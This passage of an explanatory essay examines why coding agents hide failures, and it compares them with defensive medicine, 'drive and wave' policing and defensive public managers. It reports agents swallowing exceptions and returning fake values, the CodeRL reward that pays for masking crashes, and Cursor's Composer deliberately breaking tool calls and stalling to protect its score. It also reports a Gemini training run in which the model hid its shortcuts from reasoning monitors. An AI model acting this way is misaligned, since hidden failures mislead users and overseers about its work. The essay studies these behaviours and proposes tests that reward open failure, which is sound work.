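Zero is also the correct fee in regions with free delivery, so the code that adds up the order treats a 0 the same way whether delivery is free, the region is missing from the table, or the connection dropped briefly. If the agent misspelled the table's name, every lookup fails and every customer gets free delivery, and the warning helps only if somebody reads the log. Without the `try` and `except`, that mistake would stop the program the first time anyone ran the function.

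A guard can handle the same failure openly. The checkout could refuse to charge a card until it has a fee, and ask the customer to try again. A fallback can also be open, for instance if the shop uses yesterday's fee and marks the order for review. Either is open as long as the people and code that rely on the result can still tell that something went wrong. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, calls this property failure truthfulness.

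*OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software engineering agents, includes a useful code review rule that code should handle expected failures at the right layer, with a fallback where appropriate, but should not swallow unexpected exceptions. Using `except Exception` breaks this rule because it handles a misspelled table name, which is an unexpected failure, the same way as a dropped connection, which is an expected one.

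### Fallbacks that spoil an experiment

Fallbacks that hide failures are especially harmful in prototypes. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke gives the example of grouping a wiki's pages by topic, a task he had just given to Codex. A standard tool for this is the Louvain method, which finds clusters in a network. An agent will usually add a simpler fallback in case the method fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, and the programmer may not notice which one produced the result.

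In an established application, a developer can delete such a fallback before submitting the change, but people trying out an idea seldom read the code line by line. They run a benchmark and judge the idea by the score. Suppose, with invented figures, that all the wikis are the same size and a bug makes the Louvain method crash on 40% of them. If the method sorts 90% of pages correctly when it runs and the alphabetical fallback sorts 50%, the benchmark score is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50, or 74%. The programmer may then drop a good method, when a visible crash would have led them to a bug that takes ten minutes to fix.

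### How often agents swallow exceptions

Programmers often complain that coding agents hide failures. In a reply to Karpathy's post about exceptions, one programmer wrote that models insert fake values so that a function can never fail. Parris tried to count such cases by comparing 955 files from agents' pull requests with 955 human-written files of the same languages and similar sizes. A rule-based scanner flagged swallowed exceptions 263 times in the agents' files, 42% more than the 185 times in the human-written files.

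Other forms of masking were about as common in both groups. The scanner flagged scattered fallbacks 33 times in the agents' files and 35 times in the human ones. For functions whose empty result could mean either "nothing there" or "something failed", the counts were 30 and 32. The agents' excess masking is therefore mostly in how they catch exceptions.

Even that result is uncertain. Parris both proposed the hypothesis and built the scanner that looks for the patterns it predicts, and some of those patterns are intentional in context. The result also depends heavily on which files are compared. In a pilot with 300 files on each side, Python files by agents and humans had about the same number of serious findings (0.11 and 0.12 per file). In the larger comparison, the agents' Python files had more than twice as many (0.293 against 0.129). The matching also didn't account for what the programs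 were for, even though a payment service needs more error handling than a drawing library.

Parris attributes the pattern to human raters, who may prefer a program that returns something to one that crashes. Comparing finished files can't separate the effect of this preference from that of test-based rewards. Parris suggests comparing a base model with a version trained on human feedback, which would test the explanation more directly.

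Ordinary tests may miss a masked error. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents and found that error handling was a weak spot in test coverage, in both Java and Python. Coverage measures which lines run during tests. If no test makes the database fail, the line that returns a fee of zero never runs, so the tests can't detect the problem.

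A second model may not catch it either. Parris had a MiniMax model apply the same checks to three files from a system built with AI tools. The scanner had recorded 22 failed checks in those files, and the model agreed with 5. Without a human verdict on each case, we can't tell whether the model was too lenient or the scanner too strict.

### A reward that paid for hiding a crash

Under a pass-or-fail reward, catching an exception helps only if the program then passes. Some earlier rewards paid for it even when the program still failed. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, trained a model from the company Salesforce to solve programming problems, and scored its programs as follows:

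| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program does not compile | −1.0 |
| It stops with a runtime error | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1.0 |

A program that catches its exception and returns a wrong value moves from −0.6 to −0.3. It gains 0.3 without becoming any more correct.

The training method subtracted the reward of a baseline program from each program's reward. The model wrote the baseline by choosing the most likely next token at every step. If the baseline crashed, earning −0.6, a wrong program that ran to the end and earned −0.3 scored −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, so training made the model more likely to write it.

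Le and colleagues chose this design so that their model could learn from imperfect programs that improved on the baseline. The model solved only 2.69% of the benchmark's problems on the first try, so rewarding only programs that passed might have given it little to learn from. Of the variants they tested, the one without the baseline lost the most performance.

The incentive to hide a crash is strongest on problems that the model can't solve. Suppose its program crashes, and it can either hide the crash for certain or attempt a real repair, which works with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the crash in place. Hiding scores −0.3. The repair scores on average

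*q* − 0.6(1 − *q*) = 1.6*q* − 0.6.

Hiding the crash therefore has a higher expected reward than attempting a repair when *q* is below 0.3/1.6, or about 19%. If a crash and a wrong answer scored the same, attempting a repair with any chance of working would always have the higher expected reward.

The reward scale gives the model an incentive to hide crashes, but the model may not have acted on it. A crash can also disappear because the model fixed a real mistake, and a program that then gives a wrong answer may be closer to a solution. The model gets the same reward for this kind of progress as for hiding the failure.

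### Crashes and tool errors in current training

Many training systems for coding agents published in 2025 and 2026 no longer grade failures this way. In *LEGO-RL*, as in the other pass-or-fail schemes described earlier, a repair that crashes and one that returns a wrong value both score 0. An agent can crash its program ten times while looking for the bug and still earn full reward for the final version. In one *LEGO-RL* run, agents went on to solve the task in 63.9% of the attempts in which a command had failed, and this share rose to 66.8% during training.

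Training only in this way gives a model no direct incentive to treat an exception as worse than any other failure. This weakens Karpathy's literal complaint that the reward itself makes models afraid of exceptions. A weaker form of the complaint still holds, because catching an exception occasionally turns a failure into a pass. Companies don't publish every reward they use, so some commercial models may have been trained with extra penalties for crashes.

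Developers must also decide how to treat attempts that fail for reasons outside the agent's control. *LEGO-RL* excludes attempts that end because the environment failed to start or the time ran out. These were 2.4% to 7.1% of attempts, depending on the agent framework. Attempts that reach the limit on turns or text keep their score.

Excluding broken attempts is reasonable, since a faulty server isn't evidence about the agent's work, but it also creates an outcome that is better than failing. A failed attempt usually makes the agent less likely to repeat what it did, while an excluded one has no effect. Cursor ran into this problem while training its Composer model on real use, because it discarded examples with invalid tool calls (the commands the model uses to read files or run programs). Composer learned to issue a broken call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative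 reward. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If timeouts are excluded, an agent could similarly learn to avoid the penalty by stalling.

### Making an open failure pay

The simplest way to provide the better rewards that Karpathy's mock petition asked for is to include tests that require an error. With pytest, a common testing tool for Python, a test for the delivery fee might look like this:

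```python
def test_lost_connection():
    with pytest.raises(ConnectionError):
        delivery_fee(BrokenDatabase(), "north")
```

The test passes only if the function raises a connection error, so the version that returns 0 fails. In the threshold rule, *s* is the probability that masking causes a failure on such tests. If catching every exception rescues 2% of attempts but makes another 5% fail such a test, the habit lowers the expected reward and training should discourage it.

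These tests need clear instructions because returning a default value is sometimes the right design. If neither the task nor the existing code makes it clear that the shop wants an error, the test penalizes the agent for a reasonable guess.

A developer could also reverse the order of failures on the *CodeRL* scale. A correct result would score 1, a visible error 0, and a wrong value returned without an error −λ. An exception would then work like the answer "I don't know", and returning a value would raise the expected score only above the same confidence threshold.

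The scheme would also have the same weakness as rewards for abstaining, because a model that fails often could learn to write programs that raise an error for every input.

An agent's own failures can also be open or hidden, even when no exception is involved. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a bug in the astronomy library Astropy that called for removing an unwanted data conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion, added a warning about a future change, and submitted the result after 30 to 50 steps. None of the submissions solved the task. On a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, Gemini searched and reread files in a loop until it reached the limit of 250 steps, and submitted nothing in any of its five runs. The paper calls Gemini's failure "costly but *honest*". A pass-or-fail reward gives both agents zero, even though a user can see at once that Gemini has not finished,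 while Claude's submissions look complete.

### A penalty that moved behaviour out of sight

Punishing the visible sign of a problem can hide the problem without fixing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accidental example from a small training run, separate from any production model. The run penalized reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task as intended, but the penalty also reached the model's written reasoning.

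According to passages quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of words related to such shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the model's reasoning into account, its mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

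The run did not measure fallbacks or swallowed exceptions, so it can't show that coding agents learned them this way. But a crash is a visible sign of a fault, and a reward that penalizes crashes more than silent errors could likewise reduce crashes without reducing faults.

### Where overcaution ends and gaming the test begins

An agent games a test when it raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Rewriting the tests so that a broken repair passes is gaming, because it has no value apart from the grade. A needless backup is not, because it would protect the user's files even if nobody graded the work. The function that returns a delivery fee of zero could be either. A programmer might write it mistakenly believing that an order should never stop, and a model might write the same lines because crashes had lowered its reward. Goedecke doubts that the behaviour is deliberate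 and guesses that it is a by-product of reinforcement learning.

The same code can be cautious or can hide a failure, so it is more informative to look at when the agent writes it. Composer's broken tool calls were gaming because they appeared on tasks it was likely to fail, where they did nothing for the user. Cursor also found a case that looked much more like caution. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written.

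Any one of the model's clarifying questions might have seemed sensible, since Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Asking more often as requests become less clear suggests caution. If the model asks more often as the coding gets harder, while the requests stay equally clear, it is probably protecting its score.

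Researchers could test masking fallbacks in the same way, by giving an agent the same task with two sets of visible tests. One set would check only whether the program finishes, and the other would also require an error when the database fails. The instructions would be the same for both and say that a missing fee must stop the order. An agent that returns a fee of zero only under the weaker tests is writing code to satisfy the grader, while one that does so under both has a bad habit or has not understood the instructions.

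## How much defensive medicine do doctors practise?

Defensive medicine is care that doctors order or avoid mainly to reduce their risk of a lawsuit. Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with a headache that is almost certainly harmless. If the doctor sends the patient home and the cause turns out to be a brain haemorrhage, the family may sue. If the doctor orders a scan that finds nothing, an insurer pays for it, and the patient probably leaves feeling well looked after.

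A doctor's incentive to order extra care resembles a coding agent's incentive to add a guard. Jena, Schoemaker and colleagues (2015) note in *Physician spending and subsequent risk of malpractice claims* that most doctors don't pay for the extra care they order but benefit if it lowers their risk of a lawsuit. In the threshold rule, *c* is then close to zero for the doctor, even if the scan costs the insurer $1,000.

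The doctor's loss from a lawsuit, *L*, is mostly non-financial. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) explains that claims seldom exceed a doctor's insurance cover. Insurers also set premiums by specialty and area, so a claim doesn't raise that doctor's own premium. But a lawsuit takes time and causes distress, and any payment on a doctor's behalf is recorded in a federal database that hospitals can search. Doctors therefore have more reason to fear the lawsuit itself than the size of the award. Many laws meant to curb defensive medicine limit only the award, though smaller awards may also discourage patients from suing.

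### Extra care and refused care

Assurance behaviour is extra care that protects the doctor more than it helps the patient, such as a needless scan. Avoidance behaviour is withholding care that would help, because a bad outcome could lead to a lawsuit. A surgeon might turn away a frail patient or choose a milder treatment. In *How Do Changes in Medical Malpractice Liability Laws Affect Health Care Spending*, a working paper for the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Stockley (2019) attributes both behaviours to court errors. A court may mistake needless care for good care, or bad luck for bad treatment.

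The threat of a lawsuit also restrains doctors who put income first. Some provide needless care because it pays well, and some withhold needed care because it pays badly. Both carry more risk when patients can sue. A law that makes suing harder can therefore increase some kinds of care and reduce others:

| Behaviour | What the doctor does | Likely effect of weaker liability |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Orders needless care that looks thorough | Less care |
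| Avoidance | Withholds needed care that is risky | More care |
| Overtreatment | Provides needless care that pays well | More care |
| Undertreatment | Withholds needed care that pays badly | Less care |

Total spending can stay flat even when doctors greatly change how they practise. When spending falls, the total doesn't show whether the care patients lost was necessary.

### What doctors say about themselves

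Most doctors say in surveys that they practise defensively. David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in six high-risk specialties in 2003, during a malpractice crisis in the state. Nine in ten said they practised defensive medicine, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005). Recent surveys elsewhere give similar figures. In *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings*, 95% of 340 Egyptian doctors reported at least one defensive practice during their careers.

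Such figures are a poor measure of how often doctors practise defensively. The Pennsylvania survey counted doctors who did so "sometimes or often", and the Egyptian one counted anybody who had ever done so. In *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, 59% of 211 doctors ordered unnecessary diagnostic tests at least sometimes, but only 19.5% did so usually or always. The gap is wider in *Practice of defensive medicine among surgeons in Ethiopia*, where about half of the surgeons had ordered more tests than the patient needed, but only 6.4% did so often.

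ECRI's *Study Highlights Disconnect in Physician Attitudes about Defensive Medicine and Actual Costs* (2014) describes a 2014 study in which Michael Rothberg and colleagues asked 36 doctors at three hospitals to rate each of a day's orders from 0 (not at all defensive) to 4 (completely defensive). The doctors rated 4,215 orders for 769 patients and called 28% of the orders at least partly defensive.

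The defensive orders were cheaper than average. Medical Xpress' *Measuring defensive medicine costs on three hospital services* (2014) gives a mean cost of $1,695 per patient, of which $226, or 13%, was defensive. Completely defensive orders made up 2.9% of costs, or about $49 per patient, mostly for extra days in hospital. If the ratings are accurate, removing the fear of lawsuits would save between 2.9% and 13% of costs, depending on how many partly defensive orders doctors would still place.

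The ratings may be too high. A commentary from AcademyHealth, a health research organisation, points out that calling an order defensive excuses a doctor for overusing services. Doctors may also name lawsuits as the reason for an order when they were only one of several. Rothberg and colleagues found that doctors' attitudes to defensive medicine did not correlate with the cost of their care, so their general views are a poor guide to what they order.

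### Patients who cannot sue

A better test compares patients who can sue with similar patients who can't. The US military provides one. Active-duty personnel treated by military doctors on a base can't sue for malpractice. Their family members can sue wherever they get treatment, and so can active-duty personnel who go to a civilian hospital.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to separate the effect of immunity from other differences between military and civilian hospitals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital stay off base costs $10,000 for both active-duty patients and family members, while a stay on base costs $8,500 for active-duty patients (15% less) and $9,000 for family members (10% less). Immunity can't explain the families' 10% difference, because they can sue in both places. It may explain the extra five percentage points for active-duty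 patients.

The data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Frakes and Gruber also used the closure of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients into civilian hospitals where they could sue. With both methods, they found that inpatient spending was about 5% lower for patients who couldn't sue. The difference was larger for diagnostic testing, which was 22% lower for these patients according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of an earlier version of the study. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients, though they call their evidence suggestive.

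This is the clearest evidence that doctors practise defensive medicine, but the 5% may not apply elsewhere. Military doctors are more likely to receive a salary, so they have less to gain from ordering more care, and active-duty patients are healthier than most people. The figure could also be too low for the military. Doctors on a base treat families, who can sue, as well as active-duty personnel, who can't, and may carry habits they form with the families over to the personnel.

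### Protection for emergency doctors

Three states came close to giving civilian doctors the same immunity. Texas in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina in 2005, changed the malpractice standard for emergency care from ordinary negligence to gross negligence. Ordinary negligence requires a patient to show that the doctor failed to take reasonable care. RAND's *Making It More Difficult to Sue Physicians for Malpractice May Not Reduce* (2014) explains that under the new standard, the patient has to prove that the doctor knowingly disregarded the need for such care and knew that serious injury was likely.

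Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care*, compared these states with their neighbours before and after the change. They used 3.8 million records from 1,166 emergency departments between 1997 and 2011, all for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They measured how often patients had CT or MRI scans, how often they were admitted to hospital, and the charges per visit.

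Eight of the nine comparisons showed no detectable reduction. In the ninth, charges in Georgia fell by 3.6% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 6.2%). If the nine comparisons were independent, at least one result that strong would turn up by chance about 9% of the time. All three states also limited malpractice awards at around the same time, so doctors had two new protections and still ordered about as many scans.

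Waxman and colleagues conclude that doctors are "less motivated by legal risk than they believe themselves to be", and suggest that general caution, habit and money also encourage doctors to provide more care. But most patients in their study were elderly, and Stockley notes that elderly patients are much less likely to sue than younger ones. Emergency doctors may already have had little fear of lawsuits from this group.

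### Limits on awards

The most studied reform is the damage cap, which limits what a patient can receive for non-financial losses such as pain and suffering. In an early study, *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Kessler and McClellan examined all elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. They found that reforms that directly reduced liability pressure, including damage caps, lowered medical spending by 5–9% without a substantial effect on deaths or complications.

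That result has not held up well for Medicare as a whole. Medicare began paying hospitals differently in 1984, just before the states changed their laws, and the new payments affected some states more than others. In 2006, the CBO studied the same period and at first linked the new laws to a 5.2% drop in Medicare's hospital spending, according to *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black, 2017). After the CBO accounted for hospital prices before the payment change, the drop shrank to 1.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

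Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman ran into the same problem in their 2017 study, which they summarise in the Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*. They found a similar drop after the caps of the 1980s when they used controls like those of Kessler and McClellan, but the drop shrank to nearly zero when they added more controls.

They then studied nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. Hospital spending per Medicare patient did not change significantly, but spending on doctors' services rose by 4–5%. In a separate analysis of payments to patients between 1992 and 2012, spending on doctors' services also rose where successful claims became rarer. Medicare sets its own prices, so the higher spending means doctors provided more care after the law protected them.

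Moghtaderi and colleagues examined what that care was by following about 2 million Medicare patients a year from 1999 to 2011, comparing the same nine states with 20 that had no caps. After the caps, patients had more cardiac stress tests, which check how the heart responds to exertion. CT and MRI scans also increased in most versions of the analysis, typically by 4–6%. Invasive heart procedures did not increase and probably fell, and deaths did not change.

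A companion study by the same team offers an explanation of why testing rose after doctors gained legal protection, even though less defensive medicine should mean fewer tests. Doctors investigated possible heart disease as often as before, but more of them began with a stress test and fewer with catheterisation, a more precise test in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart. They were also much less likely than before to follow a stress test with catheterisation. With less to fear from a lawsuit, doctors seem to have accepted more uncertainty. The invasive test had been the defensive choice, so a count of stress tests alone would have wrongly suggested that doctors had become more defensive.

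### Births and the price of a caesarean

Many people regard caesarean sections as a typical defensive procedure, because parents may sue a doctor who waited too long to operate. Currie and MacLeod show why weaker liability could nevertheless lead to more of them. In a simplified version of their model, a doctor operates when

*B*ₚ − *B*ₙ > (*α*ₚ − *α*ₙ)*H*.

The left side is how much more the doctor gains from operating than from not operating. On the right, *α*ₚ and *α*ₙ are the chances of a harmful error with and without the operation, and *H* is the expected liability after an error.

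Suppose, with invented figures, that a caesarean is worth $1,000 more to the doctor than a normal delivery. The chance of an error is 2% with the operation and 1% without, and an error brings an expected liability of $150,000. Operating then adds $1,500 in liability, which is more than the $1,000 gain, so the doctor doesn't operate. If a cap halves the liability to $75,000, operating adds only $750, and the doctor operates. If errors were more likely without the operation, the cap would have the opposite effect.

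Doctors earned roughly twice as much for a caesarean as for a normal delivery, so they had a financial incentive to perform one. This incentive matters only in borderline cases, where the patient's condition doesn't settle the decision.

Currie and MacLeod tested the model on a 10% sample of US birth records from 1989 to 2001, in states where the law had changed. Caps on damages for pain and suffering raised the rate of caesareans by about 5% and preventable complications by 6%. Babies' health scores at birth did not change. In one check, they found that caesareans fell in the year before courts struck down caps. Doctors who could foresee such a ruling had reason to act early, because it would also apply to births that had already taken place.

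Reform of joint and several liability had the opposite effect. Under that rule, a patient can collect the whole award from any one defendant, even one responsible for only a small part of the harm. The reform allowed this only for defendants who were at least 50% responsible, so a doctor's liability depended more on that doctor's own conduct. Caesareans fell by about 7% and preventable complications by 13%.

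Currie and MacLeod warn that studying caps alone can mislead, because states often passed both reforms together. This may be one reason other studies of caps and births disagree. Stockley cites one that found no effect on caesareans and another in which the effect varied with the patient's insurance.

*Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, which applies Frakes and Gruber's method to births in the military system, also finds suggestive evidence that immunity increases caesareans. Higher fees are a less convincing explanation there, because salaried doctors don't earn more by operating. Currie and MacLeod mention that caesareans also appeal to doctors because they take less of their time.

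### Why the studies disagree

Military immunity reduces a doctor's risk far more than a damages cap does, because immunity prevents the lawsuit, while a cap still lets the patient sue and only limits what the doctor's insurer pays. In Frakes and Gruber's data, immunity reduced spending by about two percentage points more in states without caps than in states with them. Stockley takes this as a sign that the caps had already reduced inpatient spending by about 2%, less than half the overall effect of immunity.

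The results also depend on which patients and services a study covers. In its own analysis of Medicare spending, the CBO found some evidence that caps reduced spending in acute hospitals, the setting that researchers have studied most, but spending on home care, hospices and nursing facilities increased by more. Researchers who looked only at hospitals would have concluded that caps save money.

The CBO's best estimate is that caps reduce spending on younger patients, who sue more often, by about 1% for those with private insurance and for some on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. The figure for private insurance comes from a study of large employers' insurance premiums. Stockley points out that the same study attributed a similar saving to a reform of how courts treat a patient's other insurance payments, which has no plausible connection with defensive medicine.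 Some of the 1% may therefore reflect other changes in the states that adopted caps.

### Does extra care prevent lawsuits?

Defensive medicine makes sense for doctors only if it reduces their risk of malpractice claims. Jena and colleagues tested whether it does, using more than 18 million hospital admissions in Florida between 2000 and 2009, linked to the malpractice records of 24,637 doctors. Within each specialty, they ranked doctors by average hospital charges per admission, adjusted for patients' characteristics and diagnoses. They then counted the incidents in the following year that led to a claim.

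Higher-spending doctors faced fewer claims. Among specialists in internal medicine, the fifth with the lowest charges averaged $19,725 per admission and had a 1.5% chance of an incident that led to a claim, while the fifth with the highest charges averaged $39,379 and had a 0.3% chance. The pattern also appeared in comparisons of the same doctor in different years, and it was statistically significant in six of the seven specialties.

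These doctors handled an average of 142 admissions a year, so moving from the lowest to the highest fifth of spending would add about $2.8 million in annual charges. If the extra spending caused the whole 1.2-point reduction in risk, that comes to roughly $230 million in charges for each claim avoided. Insurers usually pay less than hospitals charge, but even a tenth of that sum would be far more than a doctor would spend out of pocket to prevent one claim.

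Jena and colleagues could not tell whether the spending was defensive or whether it reduced claims by preventing mistakes. Some of it may have been worthwhile for patients if it prevented mistakes, but if it merely made care look more thorough, only the doctor benefited. They also lacked full information on how ill the patients were, although they would expect sicker patients to have higher charges and bring more claims, which would hide a link between higher spending and fewer claims rather than create one.

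The results for births are harder to explain. Obstetricians with caesarean rates in the lowest fifth performed the operation in 5.1% of deliveries and had a 5.7% chance of an incident that led to a claim. In the highest fifth, the figures were 31.6% and 2.7%. If caesareans protect doctors from lawsuits, caesareans should be rarer under immunity, but the military study found they were more common. One of the two patterns may have another cause, or a caesarean may lower the risk of a lawsuit for some patients and raise it for others.

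### The national cost

The best-known estimate for the United States comes from Michelle Mello and colleagues in 2010. *Defensive medicine through the lens of the managerial perspective* gives their figure as $45.6 billion a year in 2008 dollars, with $38.8 billion for hospitals and $6.8 billion for doctors. This was more than 80% of the $55.6 billion they attributed to the whole liability system. *Does Defensive Medicine Change the Behaviors of Vascular Surgeons?* reports that the $55.6 billion equalled 2.4% of national health spending, so defensive medicine alone came to about 2%.

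The review on vascular surgeons also reports that defensive medicine adds 5–9% to the cost of US medical care. Kessler and McClellan found the same range for elderly heart patients after certain reforms, but their study does not show that it holds for children, cancer patients or routine check-ups. If the range applied to all health spending, defensive medicine would cost the country about 2.5 to 4.5 times as much as Mello and colleagues estimated.

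Even the 2% estimate is uncertain, because it predates most of the natural experiments described here. Of these later studies, the military study supports a substantial effect in hospitals, but the studies of emergency care and recent caps do not support a substantial effect for Medicare.

The savings from a malpractice reform also differ from the cost of defensive medicine. The CBO estimates that a national cap of $250,000 on awards for pain and suffering, combined with a limit on lawyers' fees, would reduce the federal deficit by about $28 billion over ten years, or less than $3 billion a year. Until 2018, it assumed that a similar package would cut spending by 0.5% for all groups of patients. It now expects smaller savings, mainly because newer research does not show a reduction for Medicare.

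### Guidelines and no-fault compensation

Two other remedies would change what doctors are liable for, rather than how much patients can receive. A guideline safe harbour protects doctors who followed an accepted clinical guideline. If the guideline advises against scanning a patient with an ordinary headache, the doctor can skip the scan without fear of a lawsuit. No-fault compensation pays injured patients without requiring them to prove negligence.

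Stockley notes that lawmakers have considered safe harbours but that the CBO has not estimated their effect on the budget. The natural experiments give only indirect guidance. The emergency-care laws protected doctors more broadly than most guidelines would, but they barely changed the care of elderly patients. A safe harbour might still do better, because doctors would know which care they can safely leave out, while under a gross negligence standard they have to work that out themselves. But it could backfire if the guideline recommends more testing than patients need, since doctors would then have a legal reason to do all of it.

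Reform of joint and several liability is the most encouraging precedent for safe harbours. It tied doctors' liability more closely to their own conduct, and both caesareans and preventable complications fell. A safe harbour would strengthen the same link, but it could affect other kinds of care quite differently.

The nearest evidence on no-fault compensation is the military study, in which patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care by cost and fared no worse by the available measures. But that study tested the removal of lawsuits, not a new way of compensating patients. Currie and MacLeod found that preventable complications rose under damage caps, which is a reason for caution. A no-fault scheme that removed the threat of a lawsuit would need another way to discourage careless treatment, such as professional discipline.

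## How far does the comparison with doctors and other professions hold?

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer found that emergency doctors test too many patients for heart attacks but also fail to test some who badly need it. Fear of lawsuits gives doctors a reason to overtest, but it doesn't explain why the same doctors miss patients who need a test. A coding agent might likewise add needless checks because it misjudges risks, even without a lopsided penalty.

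### Overtesting and undertesting together

Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a machine-learning model on patients' records to predict their risk of a heart attack, then compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test. Doctors tested some patients with a low predicted risk and failed to test others with a high one.

Doctors may have information that a model lacks, such as how ill a patient looks, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked what happened to the patients afterwards. The low-risk patients who were tested did not benefit, and the high-risk patients who were not tested went on to suffer serious harm, including deaths. Neither result would be expected if the doctors had good reasons for their choices. Testing is also more common on some emergency shifts than on others, and a comparison between shifts confirmed that doctors were testing too many low-risk patients and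 too few high-risk ones.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a set of slides on this work, Obermeyer puts the share of wasted tests at up to 90%. A test that finds nothing isn't always a mistake, since under the threshold rule even a 10% risk of a heart attack may justify testing. Missed heart attacks are still the top malpractice claim, according to the slides. A doctor who fears lawsuits therefore has the most reason to test the patients at highest risk, but doctors miss some of these patients.

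Money doesn't explain the pattern either. In *Overuse and Underuse of Health Care*, Baicker and Obermeyer say overuse is traditionally blamed on bad incentives, because high payments lead to more care whether or not patients need it. Where doctors or hospitals earn a fee for each test, a needless test brings in money and protects against a lawsuit, so we can't infer the motive from overtesting alone. But neither motive explains why a high-risk patient would go untested, since that test would have brought in the same fee and given more protection.

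Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that doctors also make errors of judgement. Their evidence suggests that doctors think about risk too simply and give too much weight to typical symptoms, such as chest pain. Misjudgement affects which patients get tested, but fear and fees could still affect how many tests doctors order.

This is why a uniform push for fewer tests would be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 patients have a 20% risk of a heart attack and the other 900 have a 1% risk. Doctors test 40 of the high-risk patients and 180 of the others. With these 220 tests, they find about 10 of the 29 heart attacks. Halving the tests in both groups would leave 110 tests and find about 5. Using the same 110 tests on all 100 high-risk patients and 10 of the others would find about 20.

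Charging doctors for each test would do less harm than a flat cut in testing, because they would drop the tests they thought least useful. But they would still rely on their own mistaken estimates of risk. Instructions to coding agents can have the same weakness. When Gloaguen and colleagues told agents that finding nothing to fix was an acceptable result, the agents left more code unchanged, both working and broken.

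### Police officers who drove past

Blame can also make people do less. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) studied the Los Angeles Police Department after a scandal over crimes by officers in an anti-gang squad. From 1998, the department internally investigated every complaint against an officer. Recorded complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998. The department dismissed 60 officers that year, compared with an average of 13 a year removed between 1992 and 1997. Officers could not get a promotion or transfer while a complaint against them was open, and the average investigation in 1999 took almost nine months.

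Officers responded by staying in the car instead of stepping in, which they called "drive and wave". Arrests per reported crime fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002. In November 2002, the department let commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered frivolous, mainly because the backlog had become unmanageable. Arrests per crime began to rise at once and had returned to their 1998 level by 2006.

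The arrest rate barely changed at the separate Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, some of whose stations are surrounded by areas that the city police patrol, so a general shift in crime is an unlikely explanation. The city police didn't publicise the 2002 change, so it probably didn't change how the public dealt with them. However, arrest data begin only in 1997, so they can't show whether the city police's arrest rate was already falling before the reform.

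Prendergast explains the response with a model in which complaints come from suspects and from victims of crime. In simplified form, an officer who means to act lawfully steps in if

*v* + *n* ≥ *m*.

Here *v* is the value of an arrest to the officer minus the effort, *n* is the expected penalty for neglecting the crime, and *m* is the expected penalty if the encounter goes wrong or investigators misjudge it. Suppose *v* is 2 and *n* is 0. If stricter handling of complaints raises *m* from 1 to 3, the officer stops stepping in. Raising *n* to 1 would get the officer to step in again.

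In Los Angeles, *n* was probably low because victims can seldom tell whether an officer has tried hard enough. In the first quarter of 2005, only 9 of the 71 neglect complaints that the department upheld were about a failure to investigate properly. Prendergast therefore argues that tougher oversight on behalf of suspects needs to come with oversight on behalf of victims.

The fall in arrests may not have been all bad, since some of the lost arrests might have involved excessive force. After the department relaxed the complaints process, the use of force per crime rose by 35%. But homicides in the police department's area rose by 49% between 1998 and 2002, while they stayed level in the sheriff's area. That comparison is less certain because homicide trends in the two areas already differed before 1998.

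### Managers who choose the second-best option

Public managers can protect themselves in either direction. For *C. Y. A.* (short for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They call a decision defensive if a manager knowingly passes over the best option for the organisation in favour of one that better protects the manager. For example, a manager who has already decided might still hire consultants to take the blame if the plan fails.

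Managers said that an average of 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Eighty percent reported at least one such decision, and 17% said that at least half were defensive. Artinger and colleagues consider these figures conservative because managers may not want to admit to defensive decisions. But the survey question began by stating that decisions in organisations are frequently defensive, which may have encouraged managers to report more of them. Superiors passed the survey invitation down the hierarchy, and any who feared embarrassing answers may not have forwarded it.

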